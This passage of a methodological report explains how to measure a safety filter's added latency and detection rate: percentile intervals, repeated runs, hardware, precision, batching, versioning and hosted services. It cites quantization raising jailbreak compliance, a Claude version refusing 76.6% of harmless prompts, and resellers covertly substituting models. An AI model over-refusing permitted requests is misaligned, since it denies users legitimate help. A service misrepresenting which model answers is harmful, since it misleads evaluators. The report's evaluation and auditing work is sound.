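Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the chosen percentile (0.0267 for P99). With 1,000 requests, the error is about 14%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 2,000 requests. The example's P99.9 is 891 ms, higher than the fitted curve's 835 ms, so the true error may be somewhat larger.

The table applies the formula to other log-normal distributions.

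| P99 divided by P50 | Error of P99 with 1,000 requests | Requests needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | about 500 |
| 2.7 | 10% | about 1,000 |
| 4.1 (the draft's example) | 14% | about 2,000 |
| 10 | 23% | about 5,200 |

Gaikwad's rule therefore works if the P99 is no more than about 2.7 times the median. A chained filter that sends a few requests to a much slower check may well exceed this ratio, and its delays may not be log-normal. The supplier should treat 1,000 requests as a minimum and calculate the interval from the ranked delays.

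The interval matters most when a buyer has set a latency limit. In a test of 1,000 requests from the fitted distribution, the interval would typically run from about 460 to 640 ms. If the buyer requires a P99 below 600 ms, a measured P99 of 524 ms does not rule out a failure, because the interval includes values above 600 ms.

MLPerf, an industry programme of speed tests for AI systems, originally used a far stricter rule. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) sets the number of requests with the formula that pollsters use for a vote share:

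$$n = z^2\,\frac{q(1-q)}{m^2}$$

For 99% confidence, z is 2.576. The margin m is one twentieth of the distance between the percentile and 100%, or 0.05 percentage points for P99. Estimating P99 this precisely requires 262,742 requests. At ten requests per second, the test would take more than seven hours, compared with 100 seconds for 1,000 requests.

The two rules define precision differently. MLPerf's margin is in percentage points, so the measured P99 should lie between the true P98.95 and P99.05. With 1,000 requests, the measured P99 should lie between about the true P98.4 and P99.6, at 95% confidence. For the distribution fitted to Gaikwad's example, a P99 measured under MLPerf's rule would be within about 1% of the true value.

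Few buyers of a safety filter need very high latency percentiles, and the number of requests required rises quickly as the percentile gets higher. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) uses P99.9 for its driving tasks because delays there can be dangerous, even though the tests take about a day. It uses P90 for a language model whose task was not safety-critical.

### The P99 of added latency

The mean added latency is the mean delay with the filter minus the mean delay without it. The same subtraction doesn't work for percentiles, because the requests that are slowest without the filter may not be the ones it slows down most.

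The table shows two invented tests of 100 requests. In both, the filter is slow on requests that the model handles quickly.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Delays without the filter | 98 at 100 ms, 2 at 500 ms | 99 at 100 ms, 1 at 500 ms |
| Time the filter adds | 10 ms to 98 requests, 300 ms to 2 | 10 ms to 99 requests, 400 ms to 1 |
| Delays with the filter | 96 at 110 ms, 2 at 400 ms, 2 at 510 ms | 98 at 110 ms, 1 at 500 ms, 1 at 510 ms |
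| Difference between the P99s | 510 − 500 = 10 ms | 500 − 100 = 400 ms |
| P99 of the added latency | 300 ms | 10 ms |

Subtracting the P99s would hide a serious delay in test A and exaggerate a rare one in test B. The difference is still worth reporting because it shows how the longest waits changed for users as a group. The supplier should label it "change in P99".

The difference is also much less certain than either P99. In Gaikwad's example of an input filter, the P99 of the time to first token rises by 33 ms, from 234 to 267 ms. If each figure came from 1,000 separate requests with log-normal delays, the errors would be about 20 and 23 ms. Errors in independent measurements combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the difference would be 33 ms plus or minus 31 ms. Such a test could barely show that the filter slowed the slowest requests.

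The tester gets a better answer by timing the same requests in both configurations, subtracting the two delays for each request, and taking the percentiles of those differences. In test A, 98 differences would be 10 ms and two would be 300 ms, so the P99 would correctly be 300 ms.

Two timings of the same request differ even when nothing has changed, because other work on the machine slows one of them. The tester can measure this noise by timing the same requests twice without the filter and subtracting the delays in the same way. If the differences between two unfiltered runs have a P99 of 50 ms, a P99 of 60 ms between filtered and unfiltered runs may be mostly noise. Repeating each request several times in both configurations and comparing the averages reduces the noise, but it also smooths out any slow checks that occur at random.

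Using the same requests also helps when comparing whole runs. Anwar and Keshvadi compared vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, and sent both an identical stream of requests in each pair of runs, so a burst of arrivals affected both alike. With three pairs of runs at each of five settings, a paired statistical test found significant differences at four settings, while an unpaired test found a significant difference at one.

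### Why whole runs have to be repeated

The interval from ranked delays depends on the requests being independent, as the University of Virginia Library explains. Requests in the same run often aren't independent, because a slowdown can delay every request in the queue.

For example, the filter that stalled once for 10 seconds delayed 166 of the 600 requests in a one-minute test. The formula gives a 95% interval of 9.40 to 9.94 seconds for its P99. In a minute without a stall, the P99 would be 40 ms. The interval is narrow because the formula counts each delayed request as separate evidence, although one stall delayed them all.

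Anwar and Keshvadi found large differences between real runs. They ran each test three times, changing only the random seed, which determined the prompts and when they arrived. With vLLM close to its maximum load, the median time to first token was 3.0 seconds in one run, 3.3 in another and 10.1 in the third. Each run contained hundreds of requests, so an interval calculated from any one run would have given little indication of how much the runs differed. At light loads, the medians typically agreed within about 1% for SGLang and 8% for vLLM, but near the maximum load, a single burst of arrivals can determine whether a queue starts to grow.

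A more honest interval treats each run as one observation:

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Here x̄ is the mean of the results from k runs, and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier t, which allows for the small number of runs, is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five. Anwar and Keshvadi apply the formula to the logarithms of latencies, which keeps the interval above zero. For the three medians, this gives a typical value of 4.6 seconds and a 95% interval from 0.9 to 25 seconds. With five runs and the same spread, the interval would be half as wide on a logarithmic scale.

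One longer run is not a substitute, because if requests arrive faster than the system can complete them, the queue and the delays grow until the test ends. In one of Anwar and Keshvadi's comparisons, vLLM completed 4.4% fewer requests per second than SGLang and could not keep up with arrivals. In their simple queue model, this shortfall adds about 14 seconds to the median wait in a ten-minute run and about 28 seconds in a twenty-minute run. A report should therefore state how long each run lasted and whether the system kept up.

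Runs should also take place on different occasions. Anwar and Keshvadi rebuilt their test system on newly rented machines several days later and timed SGLang again with the same settings. All nine latency measures were lower, by between 0.5% and 11.7%. For a 342 ms wait, 11.7% is 40 ms, which is as much as the supplier's filter is supposed to add. If the supplier timed the unfiltered system on one day and the filtered system on another, a drift this large could hide the filter's delay or make it appear twice as long. Testing both configurations in each session, in varying order, avoids this problem.

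How much the results vary depends on what the tester resets between runs. Olympio and colleagues reduced the average variation in the median time to first token (the standard deviation across five repeats, divided by the mean) from 15.2% to 2.2% by running tests one at a time, with a warm-up before each and a pause between them. They intended this procedure for comparing versions of a system and warn that it does not predict delays in uncontrolled traffic. The 2.2% applies only to medians, so it does not show that P99 was equally stable.

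Their five repeats at each setting used the same running server, so the results leave out differences between server starts. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) restarted the server for every repeat because the memory available for requests and the state of the compiled software can change. The median variation in output per second was still only 0.4%, but a supplier can't know whether its own filter varies as little without restarting it.

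Gaikwad asks for at least three independent runs and confidence intervals when a report compares systems. MLPerf's 2019 rules required five runs of the server test and used the worst result. This discourages suppliers from picking their best run, but the worst result alone does not show how much the runs varied. A supplier with time for 10,000 requests would do better to spread them over ten runs on different days, and list the P50 and P99 of every run, than to send them all in one afternoon.

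## Which hardware and software settings must be named?

A filter's delay depends on the hardware and software that run it. The supplier's 40 ms might have been measured on an expensive graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, or on an ordinary office computer. Unless the supplier names the hardware and software, customers with different equipment can't predict their own delay, however often the supplier repeated the test.

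The same settings can also change the filter's verdicts, so the supplier should measure latency and detection on the same configuration or state how the two configurations differ.

### How each setting changes the delay

Faster chips help large filters more than small ones. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) timed several safety classifiers on CPUs, once with a desktop's resources and once with two virtual cores. With two cores, the median delay of a classifier that generates text rose from about 128 to 179 ms. The small classifiers' delays barely changed, and two became slightly shorter.

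Some reports put timings from different machines in one table. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) lists classifiers timed on a 32-core CPU server next to models timed on an A100 GPU. The paper names both machines, so a buyer can compare the complete deployments. But only timings from the same machine show which method is faster. On the CPU server, for example, two classifiers took 5.3 and 49.4 ms.

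Memory limits how many requests a GPU can handle at once. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in the KV cache. If each token needs 0.5 MB, 24 GB of cache holds 48,000 tokens, or 24 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. The 25th conversation has to wait, so a GPU with more memory can have shorter delays under load even if it computes no faster.

Operators often split a large model across several chips, which must exchange data. Gaikwad requires testers to report how they split the model, over how many chips, and what connects them. Some systems run prefill and decode on separate machines and send the KV cache between them. In Gaikwad's example, a model with 70 billion parameters stores 5.24 MB of cache per token and the network carries 50 GB per second. Sending the cache for a 32,768-token prompt takes 3.44 seconds, while prefill takes 0.5 seconds. Agrawal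 and colleagues note that models with grouped-query attention, a newer design, need one-eighth to one-quarter as much cache, which would cut the transfer to between 0.43 and 0.86 seconds.

Precision is the number of bits the system uses for each number. Language models usually run in a 16-bit format, either FP16 or BF16. Quantization rounds the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory and often time. In *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026), an 8-bit version of a phishing filter was a quarter of the size and 1.83 times as fast.

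The gain depends on the serving software, which loads the model, schedules requests and selects the routines that do the arithmetic. *Closing the Null Space* (2026) reports an image generator that took 31.2 ms per pass at 16 bits and 4,598 ms at 8 bits. The 8-bit run was slow because a software library was missing, so the program copied data between the GPU and the CPU 192 times per pass. A report that gave only the chip and the precision would make 8-bit arithmetic look about 147 times slower than 16-bit. Reports should therefore name the software, its version and any options the tester changed.

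Batching, or processing several requests together, raises total output but can make a request wait for others. If a filter waits up to 30 ms to fill a batch and then needs 10 ms to check it, a request on a quiet system can take 40 ms, while one that arrives as the batch fills takes little more than 10 ms. Many servers instead let new requests join as others finish, and some process long prompts in chunks so that short requests can run in between. Gaikwad asks for the batching method, the maximum batch size and the chunk size.

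Speculative decoding saves more time when the large model accepts more of the small model's guesses. In Gaikwad's simplified example, where the small model guesses five tokens at a time, the large model runs 0.25 times per output token if it accepts 80% of the guesses and 0.67 times if it accepts 30%. Unusual text is harder to predict, so a test on routine prompts may overstate the speed on real traffic.

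Length limits can make a filter faster by reducing how much it checks. A filter that reads only the first 512 tokens takes no longer on a 10,000-token document than on a 512-token one, but it misses any attack after that point. Output limits can also affect detection results. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, stopped chat models after 128 tokens. A human reviewer and an automated judge disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that reached this limit, compared with 12.9% of those that ended earlier.

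| Setting | How it changes the delay | What a reader can't conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type, number and memory | Determines the speed of computation and how many requests fit at once | How long the filter would take on other equipment |
| Split across chips, and their connection | Adds time for exchanging data | Whether more chips would reduce the delay |
| Precision of the model and its cache | Changes how much data the chip has to move | Whether the fast version achieved the detection rate |
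| Serving software, version and options | Determines scheduling and the routines used | Whether the method or the software made the filter fast |
| Batching method and maximum size | Makes requests wait for or share computation | How the delay will change with load |
| Speculative decoding and acceptance rate | Changes how often the large model runs | Whether the speed holds for other text |
| Maximum input and output lengths | Limits the work per request | Whether the filter read the whole prompt |

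### How batch size can change a verdict

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Even at temperature zero, when the model always takes the token with the highest score, the same prompt can produce different answers depending on how many other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to the order in which the GPU adds numbers.

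Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 10.0 and four values of 0.04. If it starts with 10.0 and adds the small values one at a time, each step gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0. If it adds the four small values first, it gets 0.16, and the total of 10.16 rounds to 10.2.

Batch size can change this order. When a batch has many requests, the GPU can keep all its cores busy by assigning each sum to one core. A small batch would leave some cores idle that way, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial results.

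Suppose the sum is a filter's score for the word "unsafe", and the score for "safe" is 10.1. When the prompt is alone in the batch, the split sum gives "unsafe" a score of 10.2, and the filter blocks the prompt. In a full batch, the score is 10.0, and the filter allows it. Real differences are usually much smaller and build up over many calculations, but they can still change which of two nearly equal scores is higher. They can also move a classifier's score across its blocking threshold if the score is already close to it.

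Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested a small model in FP16 on 32,640 token choices, processing each text alone and then in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, all among the 1,405 in which the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. Processing the texts alone a second time changed none.

As Thinking Machines Lab points out, a typical model server gives identical results if it receives exactly the same set of requests. Users see different results because the load changes, which changes the batch size. If a supplier measures detection by sending attack prompts one at a time, and then measures latency under heavy load, the filter may therefore not always give the same verdicts under that load.

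In a longer answer, one changed token can alter everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

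With batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the routines can still give different results on different types of GPU, so a report on an experiment that uses them also has to name the GPU type.

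### How much results change between setups

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on mathematics and programming problems at temperature zero. The 12 setups covered every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Results varied most for a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On a 30-problem mathematics test, where each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the setups was 9.15 points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format. On the larger MATH500 test, the standard deviation in BF16 was about one point.

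The length of this model's answers also varied across setups. On the 30 problems in BF16, the standard deviation averaged about 9,200 tokens, or about three minutes at 20 ms per token. A filter that reasons at length before its verdict could likewise take different amounts of time on different setups, even with the same prompts and model.

Short verdicts vary less between runs than long answers do. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared runs under varying server load. On three classification tests, at most 0.7% to 1.5% of items changed between any two runs, compared with 9.8% on mathematics problems with long answers.

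*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) first tested whether batch conditions change refusals in three small models. Under automated scoring, 0.51% of the safety labels changed. Manual review of 63 apparent changes confirmed only 17, which reduced the estimate to about 0.16%. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. Only one person reviewed them, so the lower estimate is also uncertain.

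In a larger test of 15 models, the automated rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Kadadekar then reran 55 suspected cases from the first test. Twenty-two labels changed with the standard software and none changed with batch-invariant routines, which is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the changes.

At these rates, batch size would rarely change more than one or two verdicts among the supplier's 50 attacks, so it is unlikely to explain a fall in the detection rate from 96% to 90%. Batch size matters more if the report publishes individual verdicts for others to reproduce, or if two filters differ by only a few verdicts.

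Higher precision reduces the problem. In another test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching changed 320 of 32,640 token choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. But according to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative is to store the model in 16 bits and compute in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as consistent.

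A test for batch effects should cover several prompt lengths. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that a batch of 16 changed more than half of the gaps between the top two scores for 384-token texts, but none for 512-token texts. Testing only the longer texts would have missed the effect.

### How lower precision changes refusals and detection

Quantization can have a much larger effect than batching. Kaya compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models with their 16-bit originals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it was not better at recognizing harm.

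The effect differed between models and tests. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on those jailbreaks. In a test where Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the share of prompts on which Qwen went on to produce harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, while Llama's rate did not change.

Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the labels of 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates stayed about the same because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. A few changed labels therefore don't show that a compressed filter is worse. The supplier should run the original and compressed versions on the same prompts and report how many detections the compressed version lost and how many it gained.

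The description "4-bit" is also too vague. Two of the formats Kaya tested average five bits per number once their scaling data is included. One increased Qwen's harmful continuations by 4.1 points, and the other, Q4_K_M, had no significant effect. Random errors as large as the rounding errors had almost no effect on average, so the specific pattern of rounding matters.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format and found larger losses. With GPTQ, a 4-bit method, Llama-3.2-1B refused 68 percentage points fewer harmful requests, although a standard measure of text quality improved. For Llama-3.2-3B, two 4-bit methods reduced refusals by 21 and 23 points, while Kaya's default 4-bit copy of the same model became less compliant. These results are compatible because the formats and prompts differed, but they show that a reader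 who knows only the model and the number of bits can't predict even the direction of the change.

Averages over several models can hide these effects. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the models together refused 18.6% of harmless prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points for one model and fell by 15.2 for another.

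KV cache precision also matters, because a server can compress the cache separately from the model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B refused 114 of 320 harmful prompts with a 16-bit cache and 107 with a 4-bit cache. That net drop of seven came from 23 lost refusals and 16 new ones. Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.4% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache.

Most of these results concern chat models, but quantization also affected the two filters mentioned earlier. At a fixed threshold, the quality scores of the original and quantized CPU safety classifiers differed by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 8-bit phishing filter agreed with the original on clear cases, but its scores on borderline cases differed by up to 77 points. Quantizing the phishing filter with a different 8-bit method removed all of its confident phishing detections. If the supplier's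 96% came from a 16-bit filter and its 40 ms from an 8-bit version, there may be no single filter that achieves both.

### What to report when the provider hides the hardware

Many customers reach a filter through a hosted service and can't see its chips, precision or batch size. Anyone who tests such a service can still report:

- the provider's region, the location of the test computer, and the network round trip between them;
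- the date and time of each run, with the time zone;
- the service tier, such as shared or reserved capacity, and any rate limits;
- the number of errors and retries, and whether the delays include them.

The tests should run over several days, during both busy and quiet hours. A hundred requests an hour for a week gives 16,800 timings, enough to show whether delays rise every afternoon or jumped once and stayed high. The report should show the results by hour and day.

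Latency minus the network round trip can still include time spent in the provider's access checks, queues and internal network, as well as the filter's computation. Gaikwad also notes that gateways can send requests to different models, retry them or answer from a cache.

Latency figures measured on different hardware can't show whether a hosted filter's method is faster than a local filter's. Suppose a hosted filter takes 60 ms, excluding network time, and a local filter takes 90 ms on the customer's own GPU. The hosted filter may need twice as much computation but run on much faster chips. The comparison shows only which option was faster for this customer that week. To compare the methods, a tester would have to run both filters on the same hardware and software, which is impossible if the provider doesn't release its filter.

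A report can also explain which results others should expect to reproduce. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that scores from its hosted judge may shift even at temperature zero. The paper's main measurements should stay within their confidence intervals on another GPU, but the wording of generated examples may differ.

### When better engineering looks like a better method

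Even on identical hardware, one filter may be faster than another because its developers spent more time on the software around it. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of NanoFlow, a system for running language models that processed 1.91 times as many tokens per second as its competitor. When its developers tested the parts separately, they found that most of the gain came from general engineering and that the core idea contributed only 16%. Agrawal and colleagues praise NanoFlow's paper for publishing this breakdown, which they say is rare.

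Agrawal and colleagues reviewed 12 evaluations. Ten passed their test for comparable implementations, and nine passed their test for tuning the competing systems. DistServe and LoongServe failed both. Each compared programs with different codebases without isolating the effect of the new method, and neither reported tuning the chunk size, an important setting, in a competing program. The evaluation of vLLM used a fixed batch size of eight, which Agrawal and colleagues found only by inspecting its published materials.

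A filter comparison can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a new filter takes 40 ms on an optimized server and an older one takes 80 ms in the software its developers released. If the older filter takes 45 ms on the optimized server, the new filter saves only 5 ms, and the other 35 ms of the difference comes from the software.

The supplier should therefore run both filters in the same software and put equal effort into tuning each. For example, it could try the same batch sizes on both and report each filter's best result that keeps P99 below an agreed limit. If one filter can't run in the other's software, the report should say so and describe the result as a comparison of complete products.

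### MLPerf's rules as a working model

MLPerf Inference has rules for most of these problems. Under the rules in its 2019 paper, companies submit their code, test logs and a description of the system, including its processors, memory and software version. MLPerf publishes this material so that others can check it. Each system is also labeled as already available to customers, a preview or a research prototype.

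In the closed division, everyone runs the same model on the same data, so the results compare hardware and software. Entrants may reduce numerical precision but may not retrain the model. Most tasks require at least 99% of the accuracy of the 32-bit reference version, so entrants can't gain speed by giving up much accuracy. The open division allows other models and methods.

MLPerf also checks that systems behave normally while it times them. One test compares a sample of answers from the timed run with answers from the accuracy run. Another sends repeated and unique inputs to see whether a forbidden cache makes the repeats faster. A third changes the random seed to catch systems tuned to one sequence of requests. Later versions of the rules added audits of up to two submissions per round, one chosen at random.

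The supplier could do the same by publishing its configuration, saving the filter's verdicts during the latency test, and comparing them with the verdicts from the detection test. The original filter detected 96% of attacks, so a 99% rule would require a compressed version to detect at least 95.04%. With only 50 attacks, one more miss would lower the rate to 94% and fail the test, so the supplier would need many more attacks to apply such a rule sensibly. It would also need a limit on false alarms.

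## Which model was tested, and when?

Language models and safety filters change after release, often without a change of name. The supplier's 96% applies to one version of the filter, protecting one version of the model, in the week of the test. If the report calls them only "our filter" and "GPT-5", customers can't tell whether the result came from the versions on sale today.

### Product names, aliases, snapshots and hashes

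| Kind of name | Example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Product or family name | GPT-5 | A product line with several models and versions |
| Alias | deepseek-chat | Whichever version the provider currently assigns to the name |
| Snapshot | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | One fixed version |
| Hash of the weights | A string calculated from the model's files | The exact files |

A hash of the weights (the model's parameters) changes if even one digit changes, so anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hash to check that they have the supplier's version. They also need the serving settings to get the same verdicts.

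A report should state whether each model name is an alias or a fixed snapshot, because aliases are easy to mistake for exact names. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose about changes to their models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently pointed to. The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is, because Anthropic's fixed snapshots have had no date in their names since Claude 4.6.

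Testers should also copy model names exactly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) lists its judge as "gpt-5-08-07-2025", where the date could mean 8 July or 7 August. OpenAI's own name for the snapshot puts the year first.

Even a snapshot name may not identify the whole service. A provider can change the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message), a safety classifier or the routing of requests while the name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let outsiders confirm that the service behind its API (the interface through which other programs send requests) matched the one in its published safety evaluation. Their scores were based on public information, so they don't cover what providers record internally.

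### Which models and settings to list

A test of a safety filter can involve four or more models, and the version of each can change the result.

| Model | What its version can change |
|---|---|
| Protected model | How many attacks succeed without the filter |
| Filter | Detection rate, false alarm rate and delay |
| Judge | Which responses count as harmful |
| Any model that wrote test prompts or played the user | How difficult the attacks are |

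In the supplier's example, the protected model refuses 40 of the 50 attacks on its own, so the filter lowers the attack success rate by only 16 to 20 percentage points. If a new version of the model refuses only 25 attacks, the success rate without the filter is 50%. The same filter then lowers it by at least 46 points, although its detection rate is still 96%.

A new judge can also change the result when the system's safety hasn't changed. If it labels two more of the 50 responses harmful, the attack success rate rises by 4 percentage points. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends revalidating model judges as versions change.

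The report should also include these settings for each model they apply to:

- **The system prompt**, in full.
- **The policy text.** A filter that checks requests against a written policy can give a different verdict if someone rewrites the definition of fraud.
- **Whether reasoning was on.** *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the changes in behavior it was trying to detect. A model may pass a safety test with reasoning on and fail with it off, and operators often switch it off to save time.
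- **Tools**, such as web search, which can bring attackers' text into the conversation.
- **Other active safeguards.** Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. A supplier that tested its filter through Azure could take credit for attacks that Microsoft's filter had blocked.

### How hosted models change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and it became less willing to answer sensitive questions. Critics objected that a change in behavior is not necessarily a loss of ability. For example, a model that always answers "not prime" scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, so a fall to 51% may mean only that the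 model's usual answer has changed.

The same caution applies to counting refusals. If a new version of a model offers safer alternatives instead of writing "I can't help", a judge that searches for that phrase will count fewer refusals, even though the model helps attackers no more often than before.

Kirgis and colleagues found a large change in behavior under a single model alias. They tested models in 20-turn conversations, with another model playing a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. In August 2025, "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behavior, such as pushing back. By October, the ratio had reversed. The comparison uses only 14 opening prompts, and the August results come from an earlier benchmark. But GPT-4o behaved about the same in both tests, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain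 the change.

Results also depended on how the model was accessed. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the ChatGPT website, even though OpenAI offers that API version for studying the website's behavior.

Filters can also change their verdicts over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly sent Wikipedia content to five systems, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's moderation filter. Refusal rates changed for four of the five, and GPT-4.1's rate reached 60% on one topic related to Israel. The moderation filter gave inconsistent verdicts on 92 items (2.95%). At that rate, one or two of the supplier's 50 attacks would get inconsistent verdicts.

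Differences between versions of one product can be much larger. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three versions of Claude Opus on 141 biology prompts. Version 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless prompts, up from 32.9%. It was no better at detecting riskier prompts, because the earlier detection rate was already 100%. A false alarm rate for "Claude Opus" is therefore of little use without the version.

Two projects monitored endpoints, the addresses where providers serve models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 of them hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, so choosing an open model doesn't guarantee a stable service. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. In one case, the host had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter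 Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Neither project tested whether the changes affected safety.

A change in score can be hard to explain. *GardenBench* (2026) recorded a slight fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's daily score on 26 and 27 July, and OpenAI announced changes to the model on 29 July. The timing suggests a connection, but scores also vary by chance. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots rate the same items every day. For most chatbots, ratings of presidential actions differed by about half a point on average after 25 days, but most of that difference was already present after one day.

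A supplier can look for changes by keeping a fixed set of prompts and running it regularly. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the share of prompts whose outcome changes between versions:

$$D = \frac{\text{prompts with a different outcome}}{\text{prompts tested}}$$

Suppose an updated filter misses two attacks that it used to catch and catches the two that it used to miss. The detection rate is still 96%, but D is 4 / 50 = 8%. Running the set twice on the same day shows how much of D could be due to chance. The set also has to be large enough to reveal small changes. If an update changes 1% of verdicts, there is a 61% chance that a set of 50 attacks will show no change, compared with 5% for a set of 300 prompts.

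Reports of repeat tests should show changes in both directions. *BioTIER* (2026) retested four models, labeled the results "May run" and "July run", and separated topics where no refusals changed from topics where the changes cancelled out.

### Does the provider serve the model it names?

Some services may not supply the model that customers request. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that hosts can reduce costs and delays by substituting a smaller or compressed version. Such a substitution could make both the latency and the detection rate in a safety report misleading.

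*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Their main method was fingerprinting, in which they sent each endpoint a set of questions and found the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one they claimed to provide, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's.

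When tested on known models, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints. At that rate, 24 endpoints would produce fewer than one false flag on average, so errors in the method are unlikely to explain most of the 11 failures. The result applies to these three resellers and does not show how often official providers substitute models.

Substitution can also distort safety results. One jailbreak method produced an average harmfulness score of 0.90 on the official Gemini-2.5-flash and about 0.67 through the resellers. A supplier that used a reseller could therefore underestimate how often attacks succeed without its filter.

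*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of a service's answers with a sample from the genuine model and checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Zhang and colleagues found that this test missed about 19% of substitutions, while fingerprinting missed 5%.

A service may mix the two models, sending only some requests to the cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for this by calculating how unusual each answer would be if the claimed model had written it:

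$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here s_t measures how unlikely the answer's t-th token is under the claimed model. H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of s_t when the model chooses the token itself. Genuine answers usually score near zero, so the test counts scores above 3. Honest hosts use different temperatures and other settings, so the test first adjusts for temperature and then compares the count with counts from a range of legitimate settings.

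With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged endpoints that served only the stated model at most 6.9% of the time. When another model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The test has a serious weakness for checking versions, because it did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. Detection rates were then as low as 33% in an experiment with short answers and zero in one with longer answers.

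The test also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude. For these, testers should use the official API and record the model name it returns with each response.

### What "Frontier Lag" found in 18,574 papers

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how often papers disclose what they tested. A search of the OpenAlex research database found 112,303 candidate papers from January 2022 to April 2026. Of these, 18,574 met the inclusion criteria, which included reporting a numerical result for at least one named language model on a practical task. The audit covers capability studies in fields such as medicine, law and programming, not tests of safety filters.

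DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, read every title and abstract and recorded the models tested, the settings, and whether the conclusion was about a particular model or about AI in general. It also read the full text of the 4,766 papers with a usable PDF. It was instructed not to substitute other dates, such as those of submission, publication or model release, for the test date.

| What the paper disclosed | Papers | Share |
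|---|---|---|
| Date of the evaluation, in the full text | 877 of 4,757 | 18.4% |
| Whether reasoning was on, in the full text | 111 of 524 | 21.2% |
| Whether reasoning was on, in the abstract | 23 of 1,044 | 2.2% |
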